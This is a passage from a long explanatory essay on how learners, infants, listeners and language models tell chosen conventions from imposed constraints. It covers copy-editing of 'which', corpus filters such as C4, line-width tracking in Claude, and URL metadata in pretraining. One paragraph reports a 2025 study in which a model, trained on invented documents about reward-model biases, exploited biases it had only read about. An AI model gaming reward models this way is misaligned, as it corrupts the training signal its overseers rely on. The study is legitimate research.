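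In 1961 the magazine's figure was 1%, or two cases, and the editors had little choice about either. In the American collection from that year, the figure for learned and scientific writing was 63%. The magazine's contributors could hardly have changed their habits so quickly on their own while other scientists did not. Olofsson first suspected grammar-checking software, because modern programs flag this use of "which", but the change happened too early for that. He attributes this to a new house rule, but he infers the rule from the pattern and does not quote it.

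The editors changed their policy while the contributors' typewriters could still print "which". By the test of changed expectations, the old mixture of "which" and "that" depended on what the editors accepted, not on any device. For contributors, though, the new rule was process-imposed, as the missing comma was for the newspaper's reporters.

The date could easily mislead a learner. Many people credit the rule's success to E. B. White's revision of *The Elements of Style*, which came out in April 1959. But *Scientific American* had made most of the change by the end of that month, so the book is unlikely to have started it. The rule had also appeared in earlier American guides, including one from 1957 that repeated wording from the British writer H. W. Fowler.

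Olofsson cites a count by Sven Jacobson, who looked for restrictive "which" as a subject in 50 issues of the *New York Times* from 1986 and found it once, in a quotation. Editors usually leave quotations alone, so a larger collection of them could show how people write when copy editors don't intervene. But many would be quotations of speech, in which "that" is more common anyway.

Manuscripts are better evidence. Jonathon Owen, a copy editor, describes the results of his master's thesis on editing in Visual Thesaurus' *How Copy Editors Are Killing Restrictive "Which"*. Just under 35,000 words of unedited text contained 126 relative clauses that could take either "that" or "which".

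| | "That" | "Which" | Share of "which" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 106 | 20 | 16% |
| After one round of editing | 118 | 8 | 6% |

The editors changed 12 of the 20 cases of "which" (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. Owen had earlier put it at about 75%, in comments on Language Log's *A quantitative history of which-hunting* (2012), while he was still working on his thesis.

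Editors clearly enforce the rule, but the writers in Owen's sample had already used "that" 84% of the time before copy editors saw the text. The title of his article is fair about the remaining cases of "which", but it overstates the editors' role in the overall pattern, at least at the copy-editing stage.

Software may have influenced the authors' wording. Owen also blames Microsoft Word, whose grammar checker flags restrictive "which", and thinks many writers accept the change before an editor reads their work. One British teacher commented on Language Log that he did not know anyone objected to restrictive "which" until Word began underlining it. But Word only started to underline grammar as people typed in its 1997 version, so software probably contributed little to texts published by 1992. Writers and editors are the main possible influences on those texts, whereas software could also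 have shaped Owen's manuscripts.

These causes also reinforce one another. Olofsson suggests that contributors who see an editor replace "which" every time may start writing "that" themselves, turning the editor's constraint into a habit and perhaps a convention. Owen describes how advocates of the rule cite how often published text follows it as evidence that good writers do, although copy editors produced some of that conformity.

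### Who invented the rule?

According to Club Troppo's *The Great Which Hunt* (2008), the linguist Dennis Baron credits Fowler alone with inventing the distinction. Olofsson also says the rule seems to have started with Fowler, who recommended it in 1926. But Owen traces the first proposal to the early 1800s and notes that the usage writer Bryan Garner lists several advocates before Fowler. Fowler therefore seems not to have invented the rule, though he may have done the most to spread it.

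Fowler's wording is better evidence than the story about him. He wrote that there would be much gain in clarity "if writers would agree" to use "that" for restrictive clauses and "which" for non-restrictive ones. He would hardly have written this if they already agreed, so the rule was probably not yet a convention in 1926. By contrast, White's revised *Elements of Style* describes careful writers as removing each restrictive "which", and so presents the rule as an existing standard of good writing.

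The reasons for the rule varied too. Fowler hoped it would make prose clearer and easier to write. In the late 1940s, Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of readable prose, recommended "that" because people used it more in ordinary speech. A contributor to *Scientific American* might have cared about neither and written "that" only because the editor would change anything else.

A learner that only has to satisfy an American copy editor can ignore this history, because the rule applies whoever invented it. But the history matters for interpreting older text. In a rough count that Owen describes on Language Log, "noun that verb" and "noun which verb" were about equally common until around the 1920s. A learner that treated the rule as ancient would classify many earlier writers as careless, when most were probably following no such rule.

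### Why corrections can be better evidence

Corrections and edit histories provide two kinds of evidence that a style guide does not. A correction shows that someone treated a departure from a pattern as a fault, which for Hart distinguishes a rule from a shared habit. An edit history also preserves the original sentence, so a learner can see what the author wrote before the editor changed it.

*Copyediting and Philosophy, Part 1* (Blog of the APA, 2026) points out that copy editors usually don't explain mechanical changes such as replacing "which" with "that", so even an edit history may not give a reason. Without the history, a reader can get an author's preference backwards. In a book review for LDSPMA, a publishing association, Owen recalls a proofreader who changed every restrictive "which" to "that" in a book whose author had apparently never used "that" in restrictive clauses. The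 printed book would suggest that the author strongly preferred "that".

A correction also shows only what the corrector wants or is required to do. One commenter on Language Log gets irritated when people impose the rule on his drafts, and decides whether to accept the change based on the politics of the situation. In comments on Language Log's *Walking into a buzzsaw* (2009), a copy editor admits that "which" sometimes seems the better choice, although her employer told her always to follow the rule. Her corrections followed the publisher's norm, which she and the author may not have shared.

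Complaints are most useful when they include a reason. If a colleague changes "Zoë" to "Zoe" and writes "we don't use accents here", the likely explanation is house style. If she writes "accents come out as question marks", the likely explanation is the mailing system. The edit is the same either way, so a record of it without the comment would not show which explanation was right.

Automatic corrections are weaker evidence of what writers intended because software makes the same change whether or not anyone cares about it. For example, Van Rossum and colleagues advise programmers to avoid spaces at the end of a line of code, since they are usually invisible and can cause confusion. They also mention that some editing programs don't preserve such spaces and that many projects automatically reject code that contains them. The absence of trailing spaces could therefore reflect a programmer's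 care, an editing program or an automatic check.

The earlier calculation can include these kinds of evidence. The learner again starts by giving a convention a 40% probability. The percentages in the middle columns are invented.

| Evidence | Found for conventions | Found for forced patterns | Probability of a convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written rule | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| A colleague's correction that calls the departure wrong | 40% | 4% | 87% |
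| An automatic correction | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Only the colleague's correction raises the probability above 75%. The automatic correction has no effect, because it is equally common under both explanations. In practice it might be slight evidence, since somebody may have chosen the setting deliberately, but that would be one person's decision even if the software then corrected 10,000 lines. How people respond to the software can be more informative. For example, programmers who restore the same style by hand after the formatter breaks are behaving as people do when they have a norm.

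### Rules a model has only read about

A language model may read a rule without applying it when it writes. Researchers test this by training models on descriptions of a behaviour and then checking whether the models produce it. This use of information from training that is not in the prompt is called out-of-context reasoning.

Berglund and colleagues introduced the best-known test in *Taken out of context* (2023). They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, and trained models on descriptions of the chatbots but no examples of their replies. One description might be that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. They then asked a model to respond as Pangolin, without mentioning German in the prompt. To succeed, the model had to follow a description it had seen only in training.

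Larger models did better, including on a harder version that required combining two documents, such as one linking a company to its chatbot and another describing what the chatbot did. Without the extra training, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 2% of the time. Success depended on having many rewordings of each description in the training data. This suggests that a model is more likely to apply a rule that hundreds of guides repeat in different words, such as the one about "which", than an instruction in a single office memo.

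Later experiments tested whether a model could work back from behaviour to description, which is closer to what a text-only learner needs to do when it meets an unexplained pattern. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on the names and described behaviour of invented chatbots, again without sample dialogue. When they showed it replies typical of one chatbot, it could correctly infer the name of at least one of them. Training on the descriptions also helped the model take on the behaviour when they later trained it to do so.

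This is the step from seeing letters without accents to recalling the memo that explains them. But success with at least one chatbot is a modest result, and each invented chatbot had a distinctive behaviour and a description written to match it. In a real corpus, thousands of rules and complaints could be relevant to a pattern, and many of them would be wrong.

Models can also describe patterns that they have only practised. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises experiments in which Betley and colleagues trained models to consistently make risky choices. When asked about themselves, the models reported being risk-taking. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained on insecure code and said that it wrote insecure code. A model might similarly be able to report that it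 omits accents, but this would describe its own habit and would not be evidence of why the staff omitted them.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer to training a model on reasons. They gave a model invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents explained which features of an answer would earn a higher score. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. It had extended the reason given in the documents, that these features raise the score, to new cases.

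These experiments show that models can act on descriptions, and sometimes on the purpose behind a behaviour, but they don't show that models drop a rule when its reason no longer applies. Testing that would require training two copies of a model on the same letters to "Zoe", one with a memo that attributes the spelling to the old mailing system and the other with a memo that attributes it to house style. If the reason affects the model's behaviour, only the first copy should switch to "Zoë" when it learns that the system is gone.

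## How do people tell a choice from a constraint?

People who see behaviour as it happens can often see what limits it. For example, a clerk who sees the company's printer print "Zoë" as "Zo?" on an envelope can tell why the company's letters spell the name "Zoe". Psychologists have tested how much this matters by showing people the same behaviour with and without a visible constraint, then checking what they copy or conclude.

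### Explaining away

Suppose a letter arrives in green ink. Out of 100 letter writers, ten prefer green and always use it, and ten have only a green pen. The two are independent, so one writer belongs to both groups. Nobody else writes in green, so 19 of the 100 letters are green.

1. Before the letter arrives, the probability that its writer prefers green is 10%.
2. Once the reader sees the ink, it is 10/19, or about 53%.
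3. If the reader learns that the writer had only a green pen, it falls back to 10%, because all ten such people write in green and only one of them prefers it.
4. If the reader learns instead that she had other pens, it rises to 100%.

Statisticians call the third step explaining away. Once a sufficient constraint is known, the behaviour is weaker evidence of a preference. In this example it is no evidence at all, so the probability returns to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero because the constraint isn't evidence against the preference. A weaker constraint has a smaller effect. If the writer also had a black pen that was nearly dry, and half of the people with no preference would have used the green one, the probability would be about 18%.

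The inference fails if the writer chose the constraint. Suppose eight of the ten people who own only a green pen do so because they like green ink. Learning that a writer has only a green pen then leaves the probability that they prefer green at 80%. Wright likewise chose to tie down the E bar on his typewriter, so a visitor who noticed the string and concluded that he would otherwise have used the letter would have been wrong.

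People also make too little allowance for constraints they know about. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked American students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (anti-Castro) to 70 (pro-Castro). When the students believed that the writer had chosen the side, their average estimates were about 60 for the favourable essay and 17 for the hostile one. When they believed that a teacher had assigned it, the estimates were about 44 and 23. Knowing about the assignment only halved the gap, from about 43 points to 21. Some gap may be reasonable, since a writer who argues an assigned case well might half believe it, but 21 points seems too large.

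### Infants and the lamp

In a well-known 1988 experiment on copying, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult who lit up a box by touching it with the forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the infants did the same, although pressing the box with a hand would have been easier. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suspected that the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free and inferred that the adult must have a reason for using the forehead instead.

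They tested this with 27 infants. In both conditions, the adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket. For 13 infants, she draped it over her shoulders and left her hands visibly free. For the other 14, she held it tightly around herself with both hands. She then leaned forward and switched on a lamp with her forehead three times. The infants came back a week later, and the experimenters counted how many touched the lamp with their heads, or brought their heads within 10 centimetres of it, in the first 20 seconds.

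Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported in 2002 that 69% of the infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands had been free, and 21% did when they had been occupied. The earlier conference paper gives 75% and 27%, apparently for the same infants, but only the 2002 percentages correspond to whole numbers of infants, nine of 13 and three of 14.

The infants' own hands were free throughout, so the constraint on the adult did not apply to those who had seen the tightly held blanket. They were in the same position as a language model on the company's new mailing system. Most of them didn't copy the odd action, but they probably hadn't forgotten it, since six of the 11 who didn't copy it pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling.

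The explanation fits less well with the infants' use of their hands. Every infant in both groups also pressed the lamp by hand, and nine of the 12 who used their heads had used their hands first, so they already knew that a hand worked. Gergely and colleagues suggested that these infants might have been trying the head touch to find out what its advantage was, or reminding the adult of her funny action.

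### Other explanations for the copying

In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) proposed that the tightly held blanket, besides occupying the adult's hands, was a strange sight that distracted infants from the head touch. They first repeated the original comparison and got nearly the same result, with ten of 14 infants copying when the adult's hands were free and four of 14 when they were occupied. In a new condition, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up game and played by kicking the ball. Her hands were still occupied when she touched the lamp, but 11 of 15 infants copied her.

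Beisert and colleagues conclude that this rules out the rational explanation, because the infants had even longer to notice the constraint. That conclusion seems too strong. An adult who kicks a ball rather than let go of a blanket might look as if she has decided not to use her hands, which would make the constraint partly her choice and a weaker explanation for what she does. The other half of their test was also weak. They tried to distract infants from a hands-free adult by putting two red smiley faces on the table, but eight of 15 still copied her, a rate that did not differ significantly from either original condition.

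If the blanket distracted infants, they should have looked less at the head touch when the adult's hands were occupied. Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, tracked the eyes of 34 infants and found that they looked at the head touch about equally in both conditions. This is not strong evidence against the distraction account, because the infants in this study did not copy selectively, so there was no difference in copying for attention to explain.

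Another explanation is that infants copy the movements they can physically match. They usually lean on their hands to touch a lamp with their heads, so they can match an adult whose hands are on the table. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) describe how Markus Paulus and co-authors, including Bekkering from the original team, tested this in 2011. In one condition, the adult rested each hand on a ball on the table. Her hands were occupied but in the right position, and infants copied her often. In a later experiment, the team mounted the lamp so that infants could lean forward without using their hands, and the difference between free and occupied hands disappeared. But the physical account does not explain why infants copied the adult who had worn the blanket throughout the warm-up, since her hands were not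 on the table.

*Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, also revises the original explanation, which two of them had helped propose. They admit that the first version was close to unfalsifiable, because it treated both copying and not copying as evidence that infants were reasoning about efficiency. They now think that infants copy the head touch when an adult seems to be teaching them how to use the lamp. If her hands are occupied, the infants learn only that touching the lamp turns it on, but if her hands are free, no constraint makes the head touch efficient, so they in effect treat this arbitrary action as a convention and learn that they are supposed to use their heads.

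To test this, an adult showed the action to some infants while making eye contact and calling their names, and to others without looking at or speaking to them. Only the first group's copying depended on the adult's hands. The ignored infants also watched from about two metres away instead of one, though they looked at her for about as long. In a second experiment, infants rarely copied an adult who stopped just short of the lamp without lighting it, so friendly attention alone was not enough to make them copy. The adult's presence in the room a week later made no significant difference, which suggests that infants weren't copying just to please her.

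Infants do not always treat a free choice as something to learn. In *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors*, infants of about the same age saw an adult whose hands were free hit a cup with her elbow, but the infants used their hands to hit it.

### Does the result hold up?

Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results.

| Study | Infants | Copied when hands were free | Copied when hands were occupied or covered |
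|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, as published in 2002 | 27 | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 28 | 71% | 29% |
| Király and colleagues, adult addressing the infant | 34 | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues, two experiments combined | 63 | 46% | 46% |

In the experiments by Heimann and colleagues, one in a laboratory and one at home or in day care, children were as likely to copy an adult whose hands were covered as one whose hands were visible. Given the sample sizes, this result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 25 percentage points in either direction, but not with the original difference of 48 points.

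Their adult did not shiver or say she was cold, so infants may not have understood that she was using her hands to hold the blanket. That can't be the whole explanation, because Paulus and his colleagues also left out the pretence of being cold and still found more copying when the hands were free. A more obvious constraint may still help. Norbert Zmyj and two co-authors had found in 2009 that 12-month-olds copied selectively when the experimenters tied the adult's hands to the table, but not when a blanket covered them.

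In the same year as the eye-tracking study, Buttelmann and another colleague reported the opposite result. In *Fourteen-month-olds adapt their imitative behavior in light of a model's constraints*, Gellén and Buttelmann (2017) showed each infant an adult whose hands were free one time and occupied the other. She switched on a lamp with her head or a sound-box by sitting on it. Infants were more likely to copy these actions when her hands were free and she had chosen not to use them.

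The difference has appeared too often to dismiss as an accident of one small study, but it seems to depend on details of the procedure that nobody fully understands. It is also only weak evidence that infants explain away constraints the way an adult might, because the rival explanations predict much of the same behaviour.

### A pen in the speaker's mouth

Experiments with adult listeners come closer to isolating the inference, because researchers can change the visible cause while keeping the sound the same. In *First Impressions and Last Resorts* (2008), Tanya Kraljic, Arthur Samuel and Susan Brennan studied how listeners adjust to an odd "s" or "sh". They replaced the normal sound in some words with one about halfway between the two. In a word like "dinosaur", listeners can tell the speaker means an "s", because "dinoshaur" is not a word.

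Afterwards, listeners labelled a series of sounds ranging from a clear "s" to a clear "sh". Those who had learned that this speaker's "s" was closer to "sh" should label more of the intermediate sounds as "s", and those who had heard the odd sound in "sh" words should label more of them as "sh". The size of the difference between the groups measures how much they had learned about the speaker.

Some listeners saw the speaker with a pen in her hand when she made the odd sounds, and they adjusted their labels. Others saw the pen in her mouth and showed no reliable adjustment. They apparently attributed the sounds to the pen and did not expect them to continue without it.

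Listeners who had only the audio adjusted to the odd pronunciations if they heard them before the speaker's normal ones, but not if they heard them after. Without a visible cause, they seem to have treated whatever they heard first as typical of her. A text-only learner could make a similar mistake if most of its documents by one writer were typed during the months when her typewriter was faulty.

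A speaker with a pen in her mouth might have an unusual "s" even without it, just as a person with only a green pen might also like green ink. In *Inferring Causes During Speech Perception* (2018), Linda Liu and Florian Jaeger studied how listeners handle this uncertainty. Their three experiments confirmed that people adapt differently to characteristic and incidental pronunciations. They also found that listeners retain information about a pronunciation whose cause is unclear, rather than ignoring it as earlier researchers had proposed, and use it to adapt once later evidence settles the cause.

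Keeping several causes open in this way preserves evidence that may be useful later. If the speaker takes out the pen and still pronounces "s" oddly, a listener who has remembered the earlier words already has many examples to learn from and doesn't have to start again.

Listeners' conclusions can also affect their own speech. *Hierarchical Inference in Sound Change* (Kapatsinski, 2021) reviews evidence that people are less likely to imitate a pronunciation if they think the speaker is not fully competent in the language. Listeners also have to decide how widely a pronunciation applies. Someone who hears an American say "butter" with a quick tap in place of the "t" might connect the tap with that word, with every "t" between vowels, or with that speaker's "t" in general.

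The tap partly reflects the effort of moving the tongue, a constraint that every speaker shares. Practice makes people shorten or weaken sounds, especially in common words. But many British speakers use a catch in the throat where Americans use the tap, and Kapatsinski notes that people tend to weaken "t" in English, "k" in Indonesian and "s" in Spanish. Ease of articulation alone can't explain these differences, so which sounds people weaken, and how, must partly be a convention that children learn from the people around them.

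### Reasons for an irregular language

Experiments on artificial languages give people input closer to what a text-only learner gets. Adults might learn a small invented language in which a short word accompanies nouns 60% of the time, with no rule about when. When they then produce sentences, they usually include the word about as often as they heard it. Children are more likely to regularise, turning the variation into a consistent rule.

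In *Adult Regularization of Inconsistent Input Depends on Pragmatic Factors* (2016), Amy Perfors tested whether adults preserve irregularity in a language because they assume it is there for a reason. She varied what learners had reason to believe about the irregularity. Adults regularised more when the set-up encouraged them to see it as something like error rather than a feature of the language to reproduce. Their beliefs about its source therefore affected what they wrote or said, even though the sentences they learned from did not explain that source.

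This shows that a stated cause can change what people reproduce, but not necessarily that they reason about speakers. Someone who hears that the examples contain mistakes may just conclude that the experimenter wants clean sentences. A better test would be to tell learners about the mistakes and then ask them both what the original speaker would probably say next and what a competent speaker should say. Learners who explain away the irregularity would keep it in the first answer, if the cause of the mistakes was still present, and drop it in the second.

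### What finished text usually omits

Most of these people could see the circumstances. The infants saw the blanket, and the listeners saw the pen. A finished letter, however, seldom describes the machine that printed it. The adults learning an invented language had to rely on what the experimenter told them. Someone training a language model could likewise state a cause alongside the text.

They also knew the alternatives. Infants know that people can press things with their hands, and English speakers know what an ordinary "s" sounds like. A reader who had never seen the name "Zoë" would not realise that "Zoe" was missing anything, so would have no reason to look for a constraint.

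Outside the laboratory, a listener who isn't sure whether the pen in a speaker's mouth caused her pronunciation can also ask her to take it out and repeat the word. That gives better evidence than her opinion about her own accent. The infants were too young to ask in words, but they could try the lamp both ways. Someone reading a letter whose writer is dead can't ask the writer or run a test like these.

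Some text does include information about how it was written. An email that ends with "Sent from my phone" gives the recipient an explanation other than rudeness for a curt reply, much as the pen explained the odd "s". But a sender can add the same line to an email she typed at her desk.

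## What do language models learn about how their training text was produced?

C4, a collection of web text used to train several well-known models, was filtered to keep only lines ending in closing punctuation. A model trained on it may therefore never see the line "Sent from my phone", which has no full stop. Filters like this remove evidence of how people wrote and add regularities that no writer produced.

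### Regularities that filters add

C4 comes from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, audited the corpus and described its main rules. After selecting pages that a language detector classified as English, the builders:

- deleted lines with fewer than three words or without closing punctuation
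- discarded pages with fewer than five sentences or with "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text
- discarded pages that contained any word from a list of obscene or offensive ones.

These and some smaller rules cut the corpus from 1.4 trillion tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks, to 156 billion.

Deleting lines from a page can leave evidence of the deletion. If a recipe says to mix the first three ingredients but the ingredient list is missing, a careful reader could guess that something removed it. Discarding whole pages leaves no such evidence. C4 excludes pages containing any word on a list that includes "sex", for example, but the remaining pages have no strained synonyms, like those in *Gadsby*, to suggest that anyone avoided the word. A model trained only on C4 could therefore conclude that doctors never use it.

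The list began as a way to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English, according to a dialect classifier trained on tweets.

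African American English makes up 0.07% of C4. The figures imply that the share would have been about 0.11% without the word list, so the list explains only a small part of the dialect's scarcity. Either the dialect was already scarce in the pages that the other filters kept, or the classifier missed most of it.

The word list also tends to remove longer pages, though it has no rule about length. The pages it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens and the ones it left about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to include a listed word. C4 therefore makes web pages look shorter, on average, than they are.

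Newer corpora use similar rules. The simple filters for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open language models, removed 76% of a pool of web pages collected between 2013 and 2024. Limits on length alone removed 40% of the pool. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses a milder form of C4's punctuation rule, in which a page apparently needs only 12% of its lines to end in punctuation.

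Smaller projects often have more specific rules. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes the filters for a Romanian corpus, and *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) describes the filters for a small English corpus that includes simple stories and transcripts of parents talking to children.

| Corpus | What the filter removes | What a model might wrongly conclude |
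|---|---|---|
| C4 | Lines without closing punctuation | Web pages have no headings |
| Romanian corpus | Lines with three or more repeated punctuation marks, such as "..." | Romanian writers never trail off |
| Small English corpus | Utterances of fewer than seven words | Parents never say "Come here" to a toddler |
| Small English corpus | "Once upon a time" at the start of a story | Stories for children have no usual opening |

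The last rule hides a real convention, while the others create the appearance of one.

A model trained on several corpora can correct some of these mistakes, because a page that one filter damages may be intact in another collection. Its training text may also describe the filters. A corpus from 2025 could include the audit of C4, but C4 could not, because its pages date from 2019 or earlier.

### How a model finds the width of a page

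Models can work out some facts about how text was produced that no document states. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied one such fact in detail, the maximum width of the lines in a text. Emails, source code, court rulings and scanned articles often have line breaks at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to know when a line is full. This is difficult because the model receives a list of numbers that stand for tokens and cannot see the margin.

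The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones, at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then gave the text to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

Each line break gives two clues about the width at which the text was wrapped. The width must be at least the length of the line, but too small to fit the next word as well. One of the researchers' examples is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters.

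| Line | Length | Next word | Possible widths from this line | Possible widths from all lines so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | fathers | 34 to 41 | 34 to 41 |
| 2 | 40 | a | 40 or 41 | 40 or 41 |
| 3 | 39 | dedicated | 39 to 48 | 40 or 41 |
| 4 | 37 | men | 37 to 40 | 40 |

An ideal reader would know the exact width after four lines. Gurnee and colleagues established that the model makes approximate use of the length of each earlier line, but not how close it comes to this ideal.

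They traced the calculation through the network using a passage wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line has reached 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum".

1. **Width.** At each line break, the model computes how many characters the line contained.
2. **Count.** Within the current line, it adds up the lengths of the tokens. The network encodes the running total as a position along a curve, with similar totals close together.
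3. **Space left.** Attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens, compare the running total with the length of an earlier line. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the margin. One of them alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several together give a good estimate.
4. **Decision.** The model combines the space left with the length of the word it expects next. "Aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model predicts a line break. In a matching passage about tin, the next word brings the line to only 46, so the model predicts "tin".

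The researchers also removed the part of the network's internal state that encodes the running total. The network's predictions then became much worse where a line break was due and hardly changed elsewhere. By replacing the total with a different one, the researchers could make the network break the line or continue it. The total is therefore a cause of the prediction, not just something an observer can detect in the network.

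Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are public. That model was much less accurate. On texts with widths of up to 300 characters, it missed the right width by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when it had only one to three earlier lines. Extra training on the task cut that last error to 6.8, so even those few lines contained far more information than the original model had used.

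### Who set the margin?

These models learn the width of a page, a fact about its production, from text alone. But a model can learn that the lines of a file stop at 79 characters without learning whether a norm or a formatter sets that limit.

The experiments with Claude could not show whether the model represents this difference. A program inserted every line break, so there were no lines broken by a person for comparison. The model would compute the same count and width if a typist had broken the lines at the same points.

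Training rewards a model for representing who or what set the line width only if this affects the text in some other way, as it often does. A typist who hears the bell near the margin may hyphenate a long word or squeeze in two more letters, which a simple wrapping program never does. A model that had read enough typescripts might have learned to recognise them. Researchers could test this by giving a model two versions of the same passages, one typed by people and one wrapped by a program. They would have to match the line lengths first, or they might only rediscover the model's count of characters in a line.

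Gurnee and colleagues mention a related possibility that they did not test. In a font where an "m" is wider than an "i", the printed width of a line predicts where it breaks better than the number of characters does. A model could in principle use this to infer what kind of font the original document used. That would be a surprisingly detailed inference about equipment, but it wouldn't show whether anyone cared how long the lines were.

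### Putting the source before the text

Developers usually know where a page came from, but in ordinary training they discard the address, author and date and keep only the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text and trained the model to predict only the text. They left the domain names out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them.

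A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared different kinds of labels for training pages. The pages came from FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only web pages that an automatic scorer rates at least 3 out of 5 for educational value. A model trained with the full URL before each page performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. Labels for topic and format, or for quality on a three-level scale, gave no clear benefit.

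The advantage of URLs was also narrower than one would expect from the 60 billion figure. It appeared when each test question followed five worked examples (47.8% compared with 46.7%), but almost vanished without them (46.9% compared with 46.7%). The researchers could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported for their method, possibly because the data, models and testing software differed.

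In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then tried finer labels on the same corpus. These are the average scores, with five worked examples, after training on 100 billion tokens.

| Label before each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full URL | 47.7% |
| Domain name only | 47.2% |
| End of the URL only | 46.9% |
| Quality on three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality to a tenth of a point | 47.3% |
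| Topic and format from 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3% |
| The same five new tokens every time | 47.1% |

With the finer quality score, the model matched the ordinary model after 60 billion tokens, saving as much training as with the URL. The finer topic labels saved about 20 billion tokens. Coarse labels probably failed because they contained too little information about any particular page, not because quality and topic are useless.

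The last row is hard to reconcile with the view that labels help only by describing the source. The same five new tokens preceded every page, so they contained no information about the page that followed. The model's attention to them still varied with the quality of the page, which suggests that it had learned to use them for its own estimate of that quality. They gave about two-fifths of the benefit of a full URL, but the differences are too small for the exact fraction to mean much.

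### Does a URL say anything about cause?

A website usually has its own editors, software and house style, so its domain name is evidence of how its pages were produced, as well as of their topic, genre and readers. To test whether the meaning of the name mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random code such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". Pages from the same site still shared a code, and the average score was 56.7%, the same as with the real names. Topic labels that another model wrote from each page's content gave 56.6%. The researchers conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents.

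Grouping pages by website can still help find causes. A random code shows which pages come from the same website, and this information is needed to look for relations that hold across environments. But the code doesn't show how two websites differ. It also has no meaning for a website the model has never seen, whereas a readable name may suggest what to expect.

Models do use the meaning of an address when they have it. The researchers made up the address www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, and invented addresses like this one slightly raised the average score of the model trained with domain names. A real address could matter more. On one common-sense test, without worked examples, the same model scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. So the equal scores for codes and names show that the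 general improvement doesn't require meaning, but they don't show that models ignore it. In these examples, the address seems to indicate a kind of writing, and there is no sign that the model has learned anything about a site's software or editors.

The test questions could hardly have revealed such knowledge, because a model can know a lot of science without knowing which websites strip accents. A full URL also reveals some of the content, since its last part often summarises the page. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues think full URLs lower the training loss so quickly because the model can copy words from the address.

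Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used labels that accurately described what produced the text. They generated artificial sentences in five steps, with two possible sets of rules at each step, which gave 32 grammars. A full label identified the set of rules used at each step. Half the training sentences had labels. They then gave the models the unlabelled beginnings of new sentences and counted how many the models completed grammatically.

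| Labels in training | Beginning of 5 tokens | Beginning of 10 tokens | Beginning of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| First three steps | 7% | 88% | 86% |
| All five steps | 0% | 74% | 82% |

Models trained with labels did much worse when the beginning was short. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to identify the rules from each model's internal state. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels, but they did better on the model trained without labels. With longer beginnings, the gap largely disappeared. Average loss on unlabelled text was about the same for all the models, so it did not reveal the problem.

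A model that can often read the answer from a label may be less likely to learn to infer it from the text. If the same happens with real text, a model trained on letters with labels for the mailing system might be worse at recognising the old system from a one-line letter without a label. This extrapolates far from 32 artificial grammars, but it fits the finding that URLs helped only on longer prompts.

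### Separating the tool from the genre

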